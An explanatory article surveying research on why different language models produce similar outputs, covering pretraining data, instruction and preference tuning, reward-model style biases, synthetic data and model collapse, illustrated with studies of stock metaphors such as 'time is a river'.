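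Developers who all start from Common Crawl can still end up with measurably different text, because each filters the archive in its own way. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to tell apart passages from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three public collections filtered by similar methods. It was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The differences are hard for people to see. On a simpler test with only C4 and FineWeb, two machine learning researchers averaged 63%, while the classifier reached 88%.

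The differences also carried over into models. Mansour and Heckel had three base models, each trained on a different filtered collection, write freely. A classifier trained only on the original collections identified the source of the models' text 89% of the time. Some of the clues were trivial, such as one collection's habit of putting a blank line between sentences. The result shows that filtering leaves detectable differences in what models write, but two collections with different line breaks can still contain the same common metaphors.

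*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives the usual argument that overlap in training data should matter because training on mostly the same examples pushes two models towards the same patterns. But models can learn the same patterns without sharing any pages. If one developer trained on a random half of the web and a rival trained on the other half, both models would still learn that people compare time to a river.

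### What a thousand tuning examples bring out

Fortier and colleagues found that models' answers are already very similar after instruction tuning, before any preference tuning. To test whether tuning creates a model's habitual metaphors or only exposes them, they tuned a model themselves and controlled which metaphors the tuning data contained.

They started with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 950 examples from LIMA, a small collection of requests and answers that contains no metaphor requests. They then added 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]" to teach the model the format. None was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The researchers also left out images that might steer the model on those topics, such as the river.

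After tuning, the researchers requested 100 metaphors on each of the five topics, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. For four topics, one image was clearly the most common: rivers for time, photographs for nostalgia, shadows for doubt and maps for language. The metaphors for hope were more varied. The tuning examples included none of the four pairings, so the model most likely learned them in pretraining. Similar images dominated, though less strongly, when the researchers trained the model on a less common format, "Like [image], [topic] is".

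Next, the researchers added one metaphor for each test topic to the tuning data. They made four versions, which used the model's most common image for the topic, its second most common, its sixth most common, and an implausible image involving food. When they added the most common image, it made up 48–92% of the answers, depending on the topic. When they added the sixth most common, it made up only 1–12%. For time, the sixth most common image was the thief, so an extra example had little effect even for a well-known metaphor.

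The model didn't learn to use the food images at first. One of the added examples compared time to a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon, in reply to the same request that the researchers later used in the test. The model went through the tuning data 14 times, but its most common answer was still a river, at 48%. The researchers had to put five to seven copies of the example in the data before the model learned to use the food image.

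Most of these runs trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The researchers also repeated the main comparison with all the weights, which produced these shares for the favourite image:

| Topic and favourite | No example added | Favourite added once | Food image added once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
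| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one, and that more varied tuning data might not solve the problem. The last column gives some reason to be more hopeful. The model never used the food images, but its favourite became less common on every topic, and for nostalgia its share fell by more than half. Unusual examples may therefore make a model rely less on its favourites even when it doesn't copy the examples. With about 100 answers per topic, the smaller drops could be chance.

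### Base models with an assistant's opening

If the favourites come from pretraining, a base model should have them before any tuning. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and let them continue. The images were varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. The researchers then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, which makes the text look like a chatbot's reply. Each model now had a favourite on every topic, though some were weak:

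| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Part of the contrast with the plain prompt may come from the format. Without the assistant's opening, the models often didn't follow the "[topic] is a [image]" pattern, and the program that extracted the images sometimes missed the main one.

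Another check gives clearer evidence that the prompt selects part of what a model has learned. The researchers put three example metaphors before "time is" and varied how conventional they were. When the examples used a rollercoaster, a drug and a storm, 82% of the continuations compared time to a river and 17% to a thief. When the examples used a library, a garden and a kettle, 27% used the river and 2% the thief, and the rest were spread over 26 other images. Both prompts had the same format, and neither mentioned a river or a thief. A base model seems to produce conventional metaphors after conventional examples and a much wider range after more original ones.

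The three base models in the "Sure! Happy to help" result, like other recent ones, may have learned from chatbot text on the web, and a chatbot's stock opening is likely to prompt them to imitate such text. Fortier and colleagues suggest that chatbot text in the training data may be why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to converge. If so, the base model may have learned the metaphors it uses most partly from earlier tuned models, and finding those metaphors before tuning wouldn't show that they came only from human writing.

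### What shared text leaves unexplained

The base models agreed on doubt and language, but for time, Llama preferred the river, while OLMo and Qwen preferred the thief. Tuned models from many companies nearly all prefer the river, so something must have moved at least some of them towards it.

OLMo 3 7B shows the shift. Fortier and colleagues print one of its answers about time after each of its three tuning stages, and all three compare time to a river. If tuning had only exposed the base model's 85% preference for the thief, there would be about a one in 300 chance that none of the three answers mentioned a thief. The tuned models received a differently worded request, so the base model may also strongly associate time with rivers, and another prompt would bring that out. Even then, tuning would have determined which association the user sees.

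Llama's most common images changed too. Given the assistant's opening, the base model most often used a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and light for hope. After the researchers' small tuning run, the most common images for these subjects were a photograph, a map and a compass, respectively. Only the river and the shadow remained the most common images for their subjects. Tuning may not have added any of these images, but it changed how often the model used them. If several companies' tuning has the same effect, their models will become more alike.

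Fortier and colleagues report from a preliminary analysis that the frequency of words in the training text can't by itself predict which images a model will favour, though they didn't examine the pretraining text directly. The frequent answer "serendipity" in Parikh's one-word census also suggests that frequency alone isn't enough. Models could still be copying frequencies, but the relevant frequency should be how often an image appears in the kind of text that the prompt suggests, which a count over the whole web can't measure. Until someone counts images within each kind of text, the claim that a prompt selects a narrow part of the web remains plausible but largely untested.

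The tuning experiments are also small. They cover five metaphor topics and one 8-billion-parameter model, tuned on about a thousand examples, while developers may use a million. Five to seven copies of an implausible food metaphor were enough to make the model adopt it. A stock phrase could easily appear more often than that in a large tuning set, although each copy might have less effect there. Commercial tuning could therefore introduce new habits as well as amplify existing ones.

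### Models trained on different text

A more direct test would be to train models on text with little in common and see whether they still favour the same outputs. Enough text exists to do this. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large open collection that shares less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb.

A model trained only on old text offers an even sharper contrast. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers and journals. They also trained a second model on FineWeb, with the same design and the same amount of computation. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's release page, provides both for controlled comparisons. If today's favourite images come from the web, the FineWeb model should most often produce the same ones as other web-trained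 models, and talkie should produce different ones. Comparing time to a river would be a poor test, because writers did so long before the web existed. Newer or more arbitrary images would be more informative.

Levine and colleagues' announcement compares the two models on knowledge, language understanding and numeracy, but not on variety or the images they use most often. Such a comparison would have to account for differences in quality between the models. Scanning errors make old text harder to learn from, and a weaker model may produce strange metaphors by mistake, which would look like variety. Some later text also got into talkie's training data, since the model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

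One result does fit the idea that pretraining copies frequencies. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that talkie tends to sound more modern than a random nineteenth-century passage. Talkie's training text spans a century but probably contains more from the later decades, when publishers produced more books, so a model that copied the frequencies in that text would sound more like those decades.

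Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Language Model from 1913* that using ordinary tuning data to turn a model trained on old text into a chatbot would give it a modern style. They trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913, then tuned it on answers built from passages of the same period. Each answer could use only words from its source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They tested the model's knowledge, reasoning and ability to follow instructions, but not the variety of its answers. Because its tuning is restricted in this way, TypewriterLM may be a better candidate than talkie for testing which habits survive without modern text.

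Levine and colleagues began talkie's tuning with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then trained it towards the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated higher. After this second stage, an earlier, smaller version of talkie was "speaking in listicles". Old cookbooks and manuals contain lists too, but the researchers attribute the habit to the second stage. Although the model's pretraining contained almost no web text, it had apparently picked up one of the most familiar features of chatbot style from another model's ratings.

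## Second explanation: tuning rewards familiar text

Other shared habits may have the same origin as talkie's lists. Preference tuning makes a model write more like the answers that judges prefer, so if the judges like familiar text, the model will learn to produce it.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Verbalized Sampling*. The paper is named after the remedy it proposes, which is to ask a model for several answers with their probabilities. They call the preference for familiar text "typicality bias" and connect it with older findings in psychology that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They argue that even a mild bias can make a tuned model concentrate on a few answers.

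### How a mild taste becomes a strong one

In its standard form, preference tuning rewards a model for high-scoring answers and penalizes it for moving away from the model it started as, which is called the reference model. Without the penalty, training can go badly wrong, as with the OpenAI model whose stories all ended at a wedding party. For a given prompt, training tries to maximize:

Σ_y p(y) r(y) − β Σ_y p(y) ln[p(y) / p_ref(y)]

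Here y is a complete answer and r(y) is its reward. The tuned model gives y probability p(y), and the reference model gives it probability p_ref(y). The second sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the tuned model differs from the reference model. The constant β sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

The two sums combine into one:

−β Σ_y p(y) ln[p(y) / (p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

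Apart from a constant, this is −β times the mismatch between p(y) and a distribution proportional to p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Like the mismatch term in pretraining, it is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible tuned model is:

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". DPO aims for the same optimum.

Zhang and colleagues then divide the reward into two parts:

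r(y) = u(y) + α ln p_ref(y)

The first part, u(y), is the answer's real quality. The second is a bonus for familiarity, and α is its strength. They measure familiarity by the reference model's own probabilities, because a model trained on a vast amount of text has learned what people usually write. Putting this reward into the optimum gives:

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Any power above 1 makes the more likely answers even more likely compared with the others. Lowering the temperature does the same to the probabilities of single tokens, so typicality bias acts like a lower temperature applied to whole answers.

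### How strong the taste is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They used two base models to compute how predictable each answer was, and tested whether the more predictable one tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

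With correctness held constant, raters tended to prefer the more predictable answer. The estimate of α was 0.57 when predictability was measured with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Each standard deviation of extra predictability multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.42 with the first model and 1.47 with the second. In four further datasets, the preferred answer was the more predictable one about 54–62% of the time, but those comparisons did not hold correctness constant, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the datasets.

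If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 1 + 0.57/0.1, or 6.7, which corresponds to a temperature of about 0.15. If the reference model splits its probability 60/40 between two equally good answers, the ratio between them rises from 1.5 to 1.5^6.7, or about 15, so the tuned model's split is about 94/6.

This example probably overstates the effect on long answers, because the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens, while the estimate of α uses the average per token. The two are equal for an answer of one token, such as a single common word. For an answer of 100 tokens, the same α would give an exponent of only about 1.06, and the 60/40 split would barely change.

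A per-token bonus can still have a large effect when one text is more predictable throughout. With β at 0.1, an advantage of one standard deviation would multiply an answer's probability relative to a competing answer's by 1.42^10, or about 33. On this reading, the bias favours predictable wording more clearly than it favours one stock idea over another.

The estimate may also include a reasonable preference for better writing, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, and could not do it reliably. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable, and judged the more predictable one better in six. Three of the less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, such as a clock that is a neon display in one sentence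 and a metal ball in the next. Eight pairs are very few, and the researchers chose four of them as extreme cases, but a rater who preferred the more predictable stories would often have had good reason.

### When sharpening makes two models agree

Suppose one model splits its answers 60/40 between the river and the thief. For each of two possible second models, the table shows how often one answer from each model would match, before and after sharpening both with an exponent of 6.7.

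| Second model's split (river/thief) | Agreement before | Split after sharpening | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 51% | 79/21 | 76% |
| 45/55 | 49% | 21/79 | 24% |

The two possible second models start out almost the same, but sharpening moves one towards the first model and the other away from it. After sharpening, two answers from the first model match 88% of the time, up from 52%. Typicality bias alone can therefore explain repetition within a model, but it makes different models more alike only if they already have the same most likely answer.

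Pretraining could produce some shared favourites, such as the shadow for doubt, which was common to Fortier and colleagues' three base models. But those models had different favourites for time, and if sharpening simply amplified each model's favourite idea, it would have made them less alike on that topic.

The calculation is more complicated when an idea can be worded in many ways, because the formula sharpens the probabilities of complete texts, not of ideas. Suppose the river's 60% is split evenly among 60 sentences and the thief's 40% among ten. Each thief sentence is then four times as likely as each river sentence, and an exponent of 6.7 gives the thief nearly all the probability. Sharpening can therefore change which idea is more likely, in either direction.

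Raters could also give both models the same favourite. The formula measures familiarity by each model's own probabilities, but people judge every company's answers by their own expectations. Suppose the raters for both models find the river more familiar, in the same 60/40 proportion as the first model. The second model, starting from 45/55, would then choose the river 89% of the time. It would agree with the first model 84% of the time, compared with 24% when each model's own probabilities define what is familiar.

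Preference tuning can narrow a model's answers whenever raters share a preference, even if it isn't for familiar text. In the usual model of preferences, if people choose one answer over another 70% of the time, the preferred answer's reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the reference model is evenly split between the two answers, tuning with β at 1 produces a 70/30 split, which matches the raters. With β at 0.1, the tuned model gives the majority's choice more than 99.9% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse, and argues that the reference model's own bias can lead to it even when the reward represents human preferences perfectly. Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as an addition to such algorithmic causes.

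### What reward models like

Reward models also favour particular features of style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five such features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote them again to remove it. To add jargon, for example, it changed a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people, four reward models and three commercial chatbots judged each pair.

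The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed with people on only about 15% of the pairs testing structure, so their preference for lists mostly reflects what people chose. They also tended to prefer jargon, but they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness.

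The data used to train these reward models may explain part of the pattern. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, and the reward models seem to have exaggerated this slight preference.

A small amount of data can be enough to create such a preference. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes a reward model that preferred answers with lists 51% of the time. Adding about 500 comparisons that favoured lists, 0.7% of the training data, raised this to 77.5%.

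Reward models differ in which answers they score highly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models short and long versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems, alongside wrong answers. The oldest model scored the long versions higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the bias towards length, penalized long answers so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

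This overcorrection may be one reason formatting and length vary so much among recent chatbots. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers penalize a single feature, such as length, training may push the model toward another feature that raters also tend to reward.

### Whether companies share raters and judges

Raters seem to share some tastes, so preference tuning can push different companies' models in the same direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence from several separate data-collection efforts that annotators tend to choose the longer answer, and Zhang and colleagues found some typicality bias in every dataset they tried.

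Developers of open models also share data directly. The four reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study were built on models from Google and Meta, but all four learned from the same collection of comparisons. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 independently chose to make preference data the same way, using answers from Qwen 3 32B as the preferred ones and answers from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B as the rejected ones. This trained both models towards whatever distinguishes the larger Qwen model's writing from the smaller one's, including any stock phrases and layout.

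Model judges are attractive because they are cheap. Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison at a dollar or more, and a model's at less than a cent. He describes model judgments as more consistent than human ones but more systematically biased. GPT-4, for instance, tends to favour longer answers and answers like its own. If several developers use the same judge, its biases will affect all their models.

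Fein and colleagues looked for such a bias towards particular models' styles. They measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of each of ten models, compared with the others, and correlated this with the rewards. The correlations could be positive or negative, and their average strength was only about 0.1, though it reached 0.2–0.4 for some combinations. They point out that widely used public preference datasets contain many answers from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, so reward models trained on them may learn to recognize and reward those styles.

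Model judges, however, may not share people's preference for predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their tuning stages and had the model from each stage judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. When asked which story was better, no tuned judge preferred the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point more than its base model did, though the uncertainty allows for an increase of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. When asked which story was more creative, the tuned judges gave more weight to length than their base models had. Judges like these seem more likely to pass on a preference for long answers than a new preference for familiar ones.

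NVIDIA has used human comparisons from the contractor Scale AI together with judgments by models, but there is little public evidence on whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rely on the same annotators or judges. Lambert reports that the industry sees human preference data as a major competitive advantage, which gives companies a reason to keep it private. The case for shared raters is therefore strongest for open models.

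### Whether preference tuning is the stage responsible

If preference tuning pulls a model towards familiar text, its writing should become more predictable at that stage. Nik Khah and Bahreini's study allows a direct check, because they also had the model at each training stage write 20 stories for each of ten prompts. They used the base model from the other family to measure how predictable the stories were.

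| Change from the base model's stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise per token after instruction tuning | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| Surprise per token after DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% |

Instruction tuning made the stories more predictable to an outside base model, but DPO did not increase their predictability further. This counts against typicality bias as the main cause in these two families. DPO did make the stories more predictable to each family's own fully tuned model, so it continued to change their style.

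This result agrees with Fortier and colleagues' finding that models' answers are already very similar before preference tuning. West and Potts, however, found that their larger models became much more predictable in games after the later stages. The stage that matters most may differ between models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites research in which some models lost most of their variety in instruction tuning and others in DPO.

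Experiments by Skobelev and colleagues show that training on example answers doesn't have to make a model's answers less varied. They asked four tuned models survey questions. For three of the models, two answers to the same question typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. After further training on enough real survey responses, all four models came close to the human rate. The effect of instruction tuning on variety therefore depends partly on how varied its examples are.

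Raters' tastes can also enter through those examples. In a common method called rejection sampling, a model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the developer trains the model on the chosen answers, as in instruction tuning. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 in a similar way. So if a model loses variety during instruction tuning, researchers can't rule out raters' preferences as a cause unless the developer has documented where the examples came from.

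### Variety among good answers

A model's answers can be varied because many of them are bad. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), Shypula, Li and colleagues argue that variety has little practical use unless the answers are also good, and that preference tuning looks less harmful when we also consider quality.

They tested this first on computer programs, where software can check both quality and meaning. Each of 108 prompts described a kind of input and left open what the program should do with it. Models from the Llama and Tülu families wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two valid programs counted as different if their results differed. The researchers also collected stories for 100 writing prompts and used GPT-4.1 mini to judge the stories' quality and similarity.

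The table compares preference-tuned models with models from the same family that had only instruction tuning. The numbers are differences in standard deviations, and a positive number means the preference-tuned models were more varied.

| Measure of variety | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in meaning, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Difference in meaning, counting quality | +0.77 | +1.54 |
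| Valid programs only | −1.31 | not tested |

The preference-tuned models' output was less varied when quality was ignored, but more varied on a measure that took quality into account. They also scored higher than the base models on that measure, by 1.29 for programs and 1.53 for stories. Among valid programs alone, however, the preference-tuned models' output was more repetitive.

These results are compatible. Suppose one model writes 32 programs, of which eight work, all different. A second model writes 28 that work, but only 14 of them are distinct. The second model repeats itself far more, but still gives its user six more distinct working programs to choose from. Zhang and colleagues' formula predicts this combination, because its quality term removes bad answers while its exponent concentrates probability on the most likely good ones.

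The result for programs is stronger than the result for stories because it doesn't depend on taste. GPT-4.1 mini scored the quality of the stories, and a model judge may give higher scores to the polished style that preference tuning produces.

The benefit should also depend on how often a model fails without preference tuning. Writing a working program is hard for a base model, so tuning can improve quality a lot. Almost any model can write an acceptable metaphor about time, so tuning can improve quality only a little, and the loss of variety is easier to notice. Shypula and colleagues measured variety within each model, so their results don't show whether the good answers that preference tuning adds are the same ones another developer's model would give.

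## Third explanation: models are tuned on other models' writing

Instruction tuning requires thousands or even millions of example answers. Paying people to write them is expensive, so developers often use answers from an existing model, sometimes a competitor's. They call such text synthetic data. A new model trained on a competing model's answers may pick up that model's habits. Chatbot answers also end up on the web, where developers collect text for their next base models. Training on each other's output may therefore make different companies' models sound alike.

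### How habits pass from one model to another

As in pretraining, a model that learns its tuning examples perfectly reproduces the frequencies in them. Suppose the model that wrote the examples, called the teacher, compares time to a river in 90% of its answers and to a thief in 10%. A student model that learns perfectly from these answers will have the same split, so two of its answers will use the same comparison 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If two companies each tune a model perfectly on this teacher's answers, an answer from one model will also match an answer from the other 82% of the time, regardless of how often each base model used either comparison.

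Adding a second teacher makes the student more varied only if the teachers differ, so the more alike today's models are, the less a developer gains by mixing them. If half the examples come from a second teacher that chooses the river only one time in ten, the student learns an even split, and two of its answers match 50% of the time. If the second teacher also chooses the river nine times in ten, the student is as repetitive as before.

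Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's style passes to models tuned on its writing. They tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT-written dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They then tuned two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. A classifier told these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

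In these experiments, the tuning examples clearly had more influence than the base model on what made the writing recognizable. But the classifier relies heavily on vocabulary and layout, so the results are weaker evidence that the student also picks up the teacher's ideas. In Fortier and colleagues' experiments with added metaphors, the model needed several copies of an implausible metaphor before using it. A large collection could supply those copies, because a teacher model that tends to produce a particular idea will repeat it throughout.

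Synthetic answers are also more uniform than human ones, as Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) found in *SCAR*. They took people's answers to general requests and programming questions, and had chatbots rewrite them, keeping the content but changing the style. They also had chatbots answer the same requests from scratch.

For the general requests, the researchers used a language model to measure how unexpected each answer was, given the request. The standard deviation of this score was 1.53 for the human answers, 1.52 for GPT-3.5's rewrites and only 0.64 for the answers GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch. GPT-3.5's own answers were therefore more uniform in content as well as style. When asked about sorting algorithms, for instance, it consistently suggested familiar ones such as merge sort, while people also suggested oddities such as Stooge sort.

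Developers have a reason to prefer the uniform examples, which tended to produce better models. After tuning on the human answers to programming questions, a version of Llama specialized in code solved 26.6% of test problems on the first attempt. It solved 29.8% after tuning on GPT-3.5's rewrites and 31.0% after tuning on GPT-3.5's own answers. But uniformity didn't make up for poor quality, since answers from a weaker chatbot, Llama 2 13B, gave no improvement over the human ones.

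### Documented cases and suspected ones

The best-documented cases are open models whose developers publish their tuning data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the sources of the tuning data for OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote about 2.3 million examples for the Think versions, which write out their reasoning before answering. The Instruct versions, which answer directly, were tuned on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

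Microsoft's Phi-4 also gives answers that resemble those of other companies' models, and Sun and colleagues note that its training used a substantial amount of synthetic data. Their classifier trained without Phi-4's answers attributed most of them to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Another, trained on Phi-4's answers but not DeepSeek's, attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek's answers to Phi-4.

Classifiers trained without examples of Claude's or Gemini's answers also tended to attribute those answers to ChatGPT, as they did with Grok's. These models may have learned from ChatGPT's answers too, but shared pretraining text or raters with similar tastes could produce the same resemblance. The companies behind these closed models don't publish their tuning data, so without an admission or records of the copying, any claim that one model imitated another remains an allegation.

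### Chatbot text on the web

A developer can also train on a rival model's writing unintentionally, by collecting web pages that contain it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the digital world as already saturated with synthetic data but does not measure its share. The estimate that models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 covers only one kind of text. To the extent that web collections do contain chatbot text, this explanation overlaps with the one based on shared pretraining text, because some of the text companies share would have been written by earlier chatbots.

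Researchers use the term model collapse for the loss of variety that could occur over generations if models keep learning from their predecessors. Mode collapse is a different problem, in which a single model's answers become concentrated. In a simple version of model collapse, numbers from a bell curve stand in for text. Each generation estimates the curve's average and variance from n numbers, then draws n new numbers from its estimate. If the next generation uses only these new numbers, it tends to miss rare values, and the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

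Keeping the original data and every later generation's output prevents this. The expected variance then settles at a fixed fraction of the original:

α_n = sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

With 200 numbers per generation, this fraction is 99.2%, so almost nothing is lost.

Qiao and colleagues prove that selection can remove this protection. If each generation adds only the numbers closest to a preferred target, the variance shrinks to zero even though the original data remains in the pool. They focus mainly on institutions such as hospitals, which may check synthetic data against their own incomplete records, but the same mathematics applies when people choose the outputs they like best, for example by posting only their favourite chatbot answers.

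In this theory, the average moves to the target as the variance shrinks. Two companies' models would therefore become alike if selection favoured the same target for both, but with different targets each would become repetitive in its own way. The theory is much simpler than the web, where people keep adding new text and have many different preferences. It shows how a cycle of imitation could reduce variety, but we can't tell from it how far this has happened.

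### How OLMo 3 lost variety

Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, including the base model that the others started from. The Think and Instruct lines each went through instruction tuning, preference tuning with DPO, and reinforcement learning mainly on checkable answers. Six other models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

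The researchers used 15 tasks, including maths, programming, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. Each model gave 16 answers to each prompt, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. After removing any written-out reasoning, they measured variety in meaning as one minus the average embedding similarity among the 16 answers. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

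| Line | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (two teachers) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (more sources) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The researchers also calculated an effective number of different answers, similar to the effective number of metaphors in Schaeffer and colleagues' study. Sixteen answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 different ones, compared with about 1.8 for the final Think or Instruct model.

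Karouzos and colleagues link the large first drop in the Think line to its having only two teachers. But the comparison has a serious confound, because the Instruct line started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its variety, not from the base model. Further instruction tuning on broader data then restored some of that variety. That recovery suggests that new examples can partly reverse the narrowing, but it doesn't show how much variety the same examples would have removed from the base model.

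One set of examples also contained long reasoning, while the other contained direct answers and calls to software tools. Neither line was compared with a version trained only on people's answers, so the study can't show how much of the loss comes from training on examples written by models. Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiment suggests that human examples could make a difference.

RL-Zero had no example answers to copy, so its 93% fits the idea that copying reduces variety. But it also skipped preference tuning, and its quality changed less than that of the other lines. On a set of school maths problems, the four main RL-Zero models answered 50–61% correctly at the first attempt, compared with 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model. Some of RL-Zero's variety therefore came from mistakes.

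The other lines also lost some variety because they made fewer mistakes. The researchers repeated the measurement on six tasks with checkable answers, counting only the correct ones. About 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% on maths, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests.

The wording of the answers often became more varied while their meaning became less so. For stories, the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for the final Think model, while a score based on the number of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. For both final models, this score rose on ten of the 15 tasks. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuned models express much the same content in varied words. But part of the increase may be because base models are prone to loops at low temperatures, and a looping answer contains few distinct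 word sequences.

GPT-4.1 mini rated the less varied stories from the final Think and Instruct models better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But the untuned base model is a weak baseline, and RL-Zero's stories won only about half of their comparisons with it.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning narrowed the Think models' answers. They suppressed the reasoning and concluded that variety didn't recover. Their detailed results support this on most tasks, but on the three summarization tasks, the distance between the final Think model's answers roughly doubled. The summaries also got worse, so much of the added variety may have come from lower quality.

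### At which stage variety disappears

The three explanations predict that a model will lose variety at different stages of training. If its most common answers come from pretraining, variety should fall as soon as it is trained to answer as an assistant, whoever wrote the examples. If typicality bias is the cause, variety should fall mainly in preference tuning. If models imitate other models' writing, variety should fall in instruction tuning, and the loss should depend on who wrote the examples.

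The table compares the tuning stages in three studies by the average embedding distance between two answers to the same prompt. The figures for Karouzos and colleagues are averages over the 15 tasks. Each study used a different embedding model, so the percentage changes are easier to compare than the distances.

| Study | Answers compared | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Change |
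|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Within OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.120 | 0.104 | −14% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Within OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 0.190 | 0.119 | −37% |
| Fortier and colleagues | Within OLMo 3 7B | 0.210 | 0.178 | −15% |
| Fortier and colleagues | Within OLMo 3 32B | 0.188 | 0.163 | −13% |
| Fortier and colleagues | Within Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.294 | 0.198 | −33% |
| Fortier and colleagues | Within Tülu 3 70B | 0.268 | 0.181 | −32% |
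| Qiu and colleagues | Between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 | 0.252 | 0.172 | −32% |

Fortier and colleagues describe the change after instruction tuning as modest, but in the two Tülu models, preference tuning removed about a third of the remaining distance. They left base models out of this comparison, so it can't show how much variety instruction tuning had removed. They also found that the prompts with the most uniform answers after one stage nearly always had the most uniform answers after the next, so preference tuning seems to have strengthened an existing pattern.

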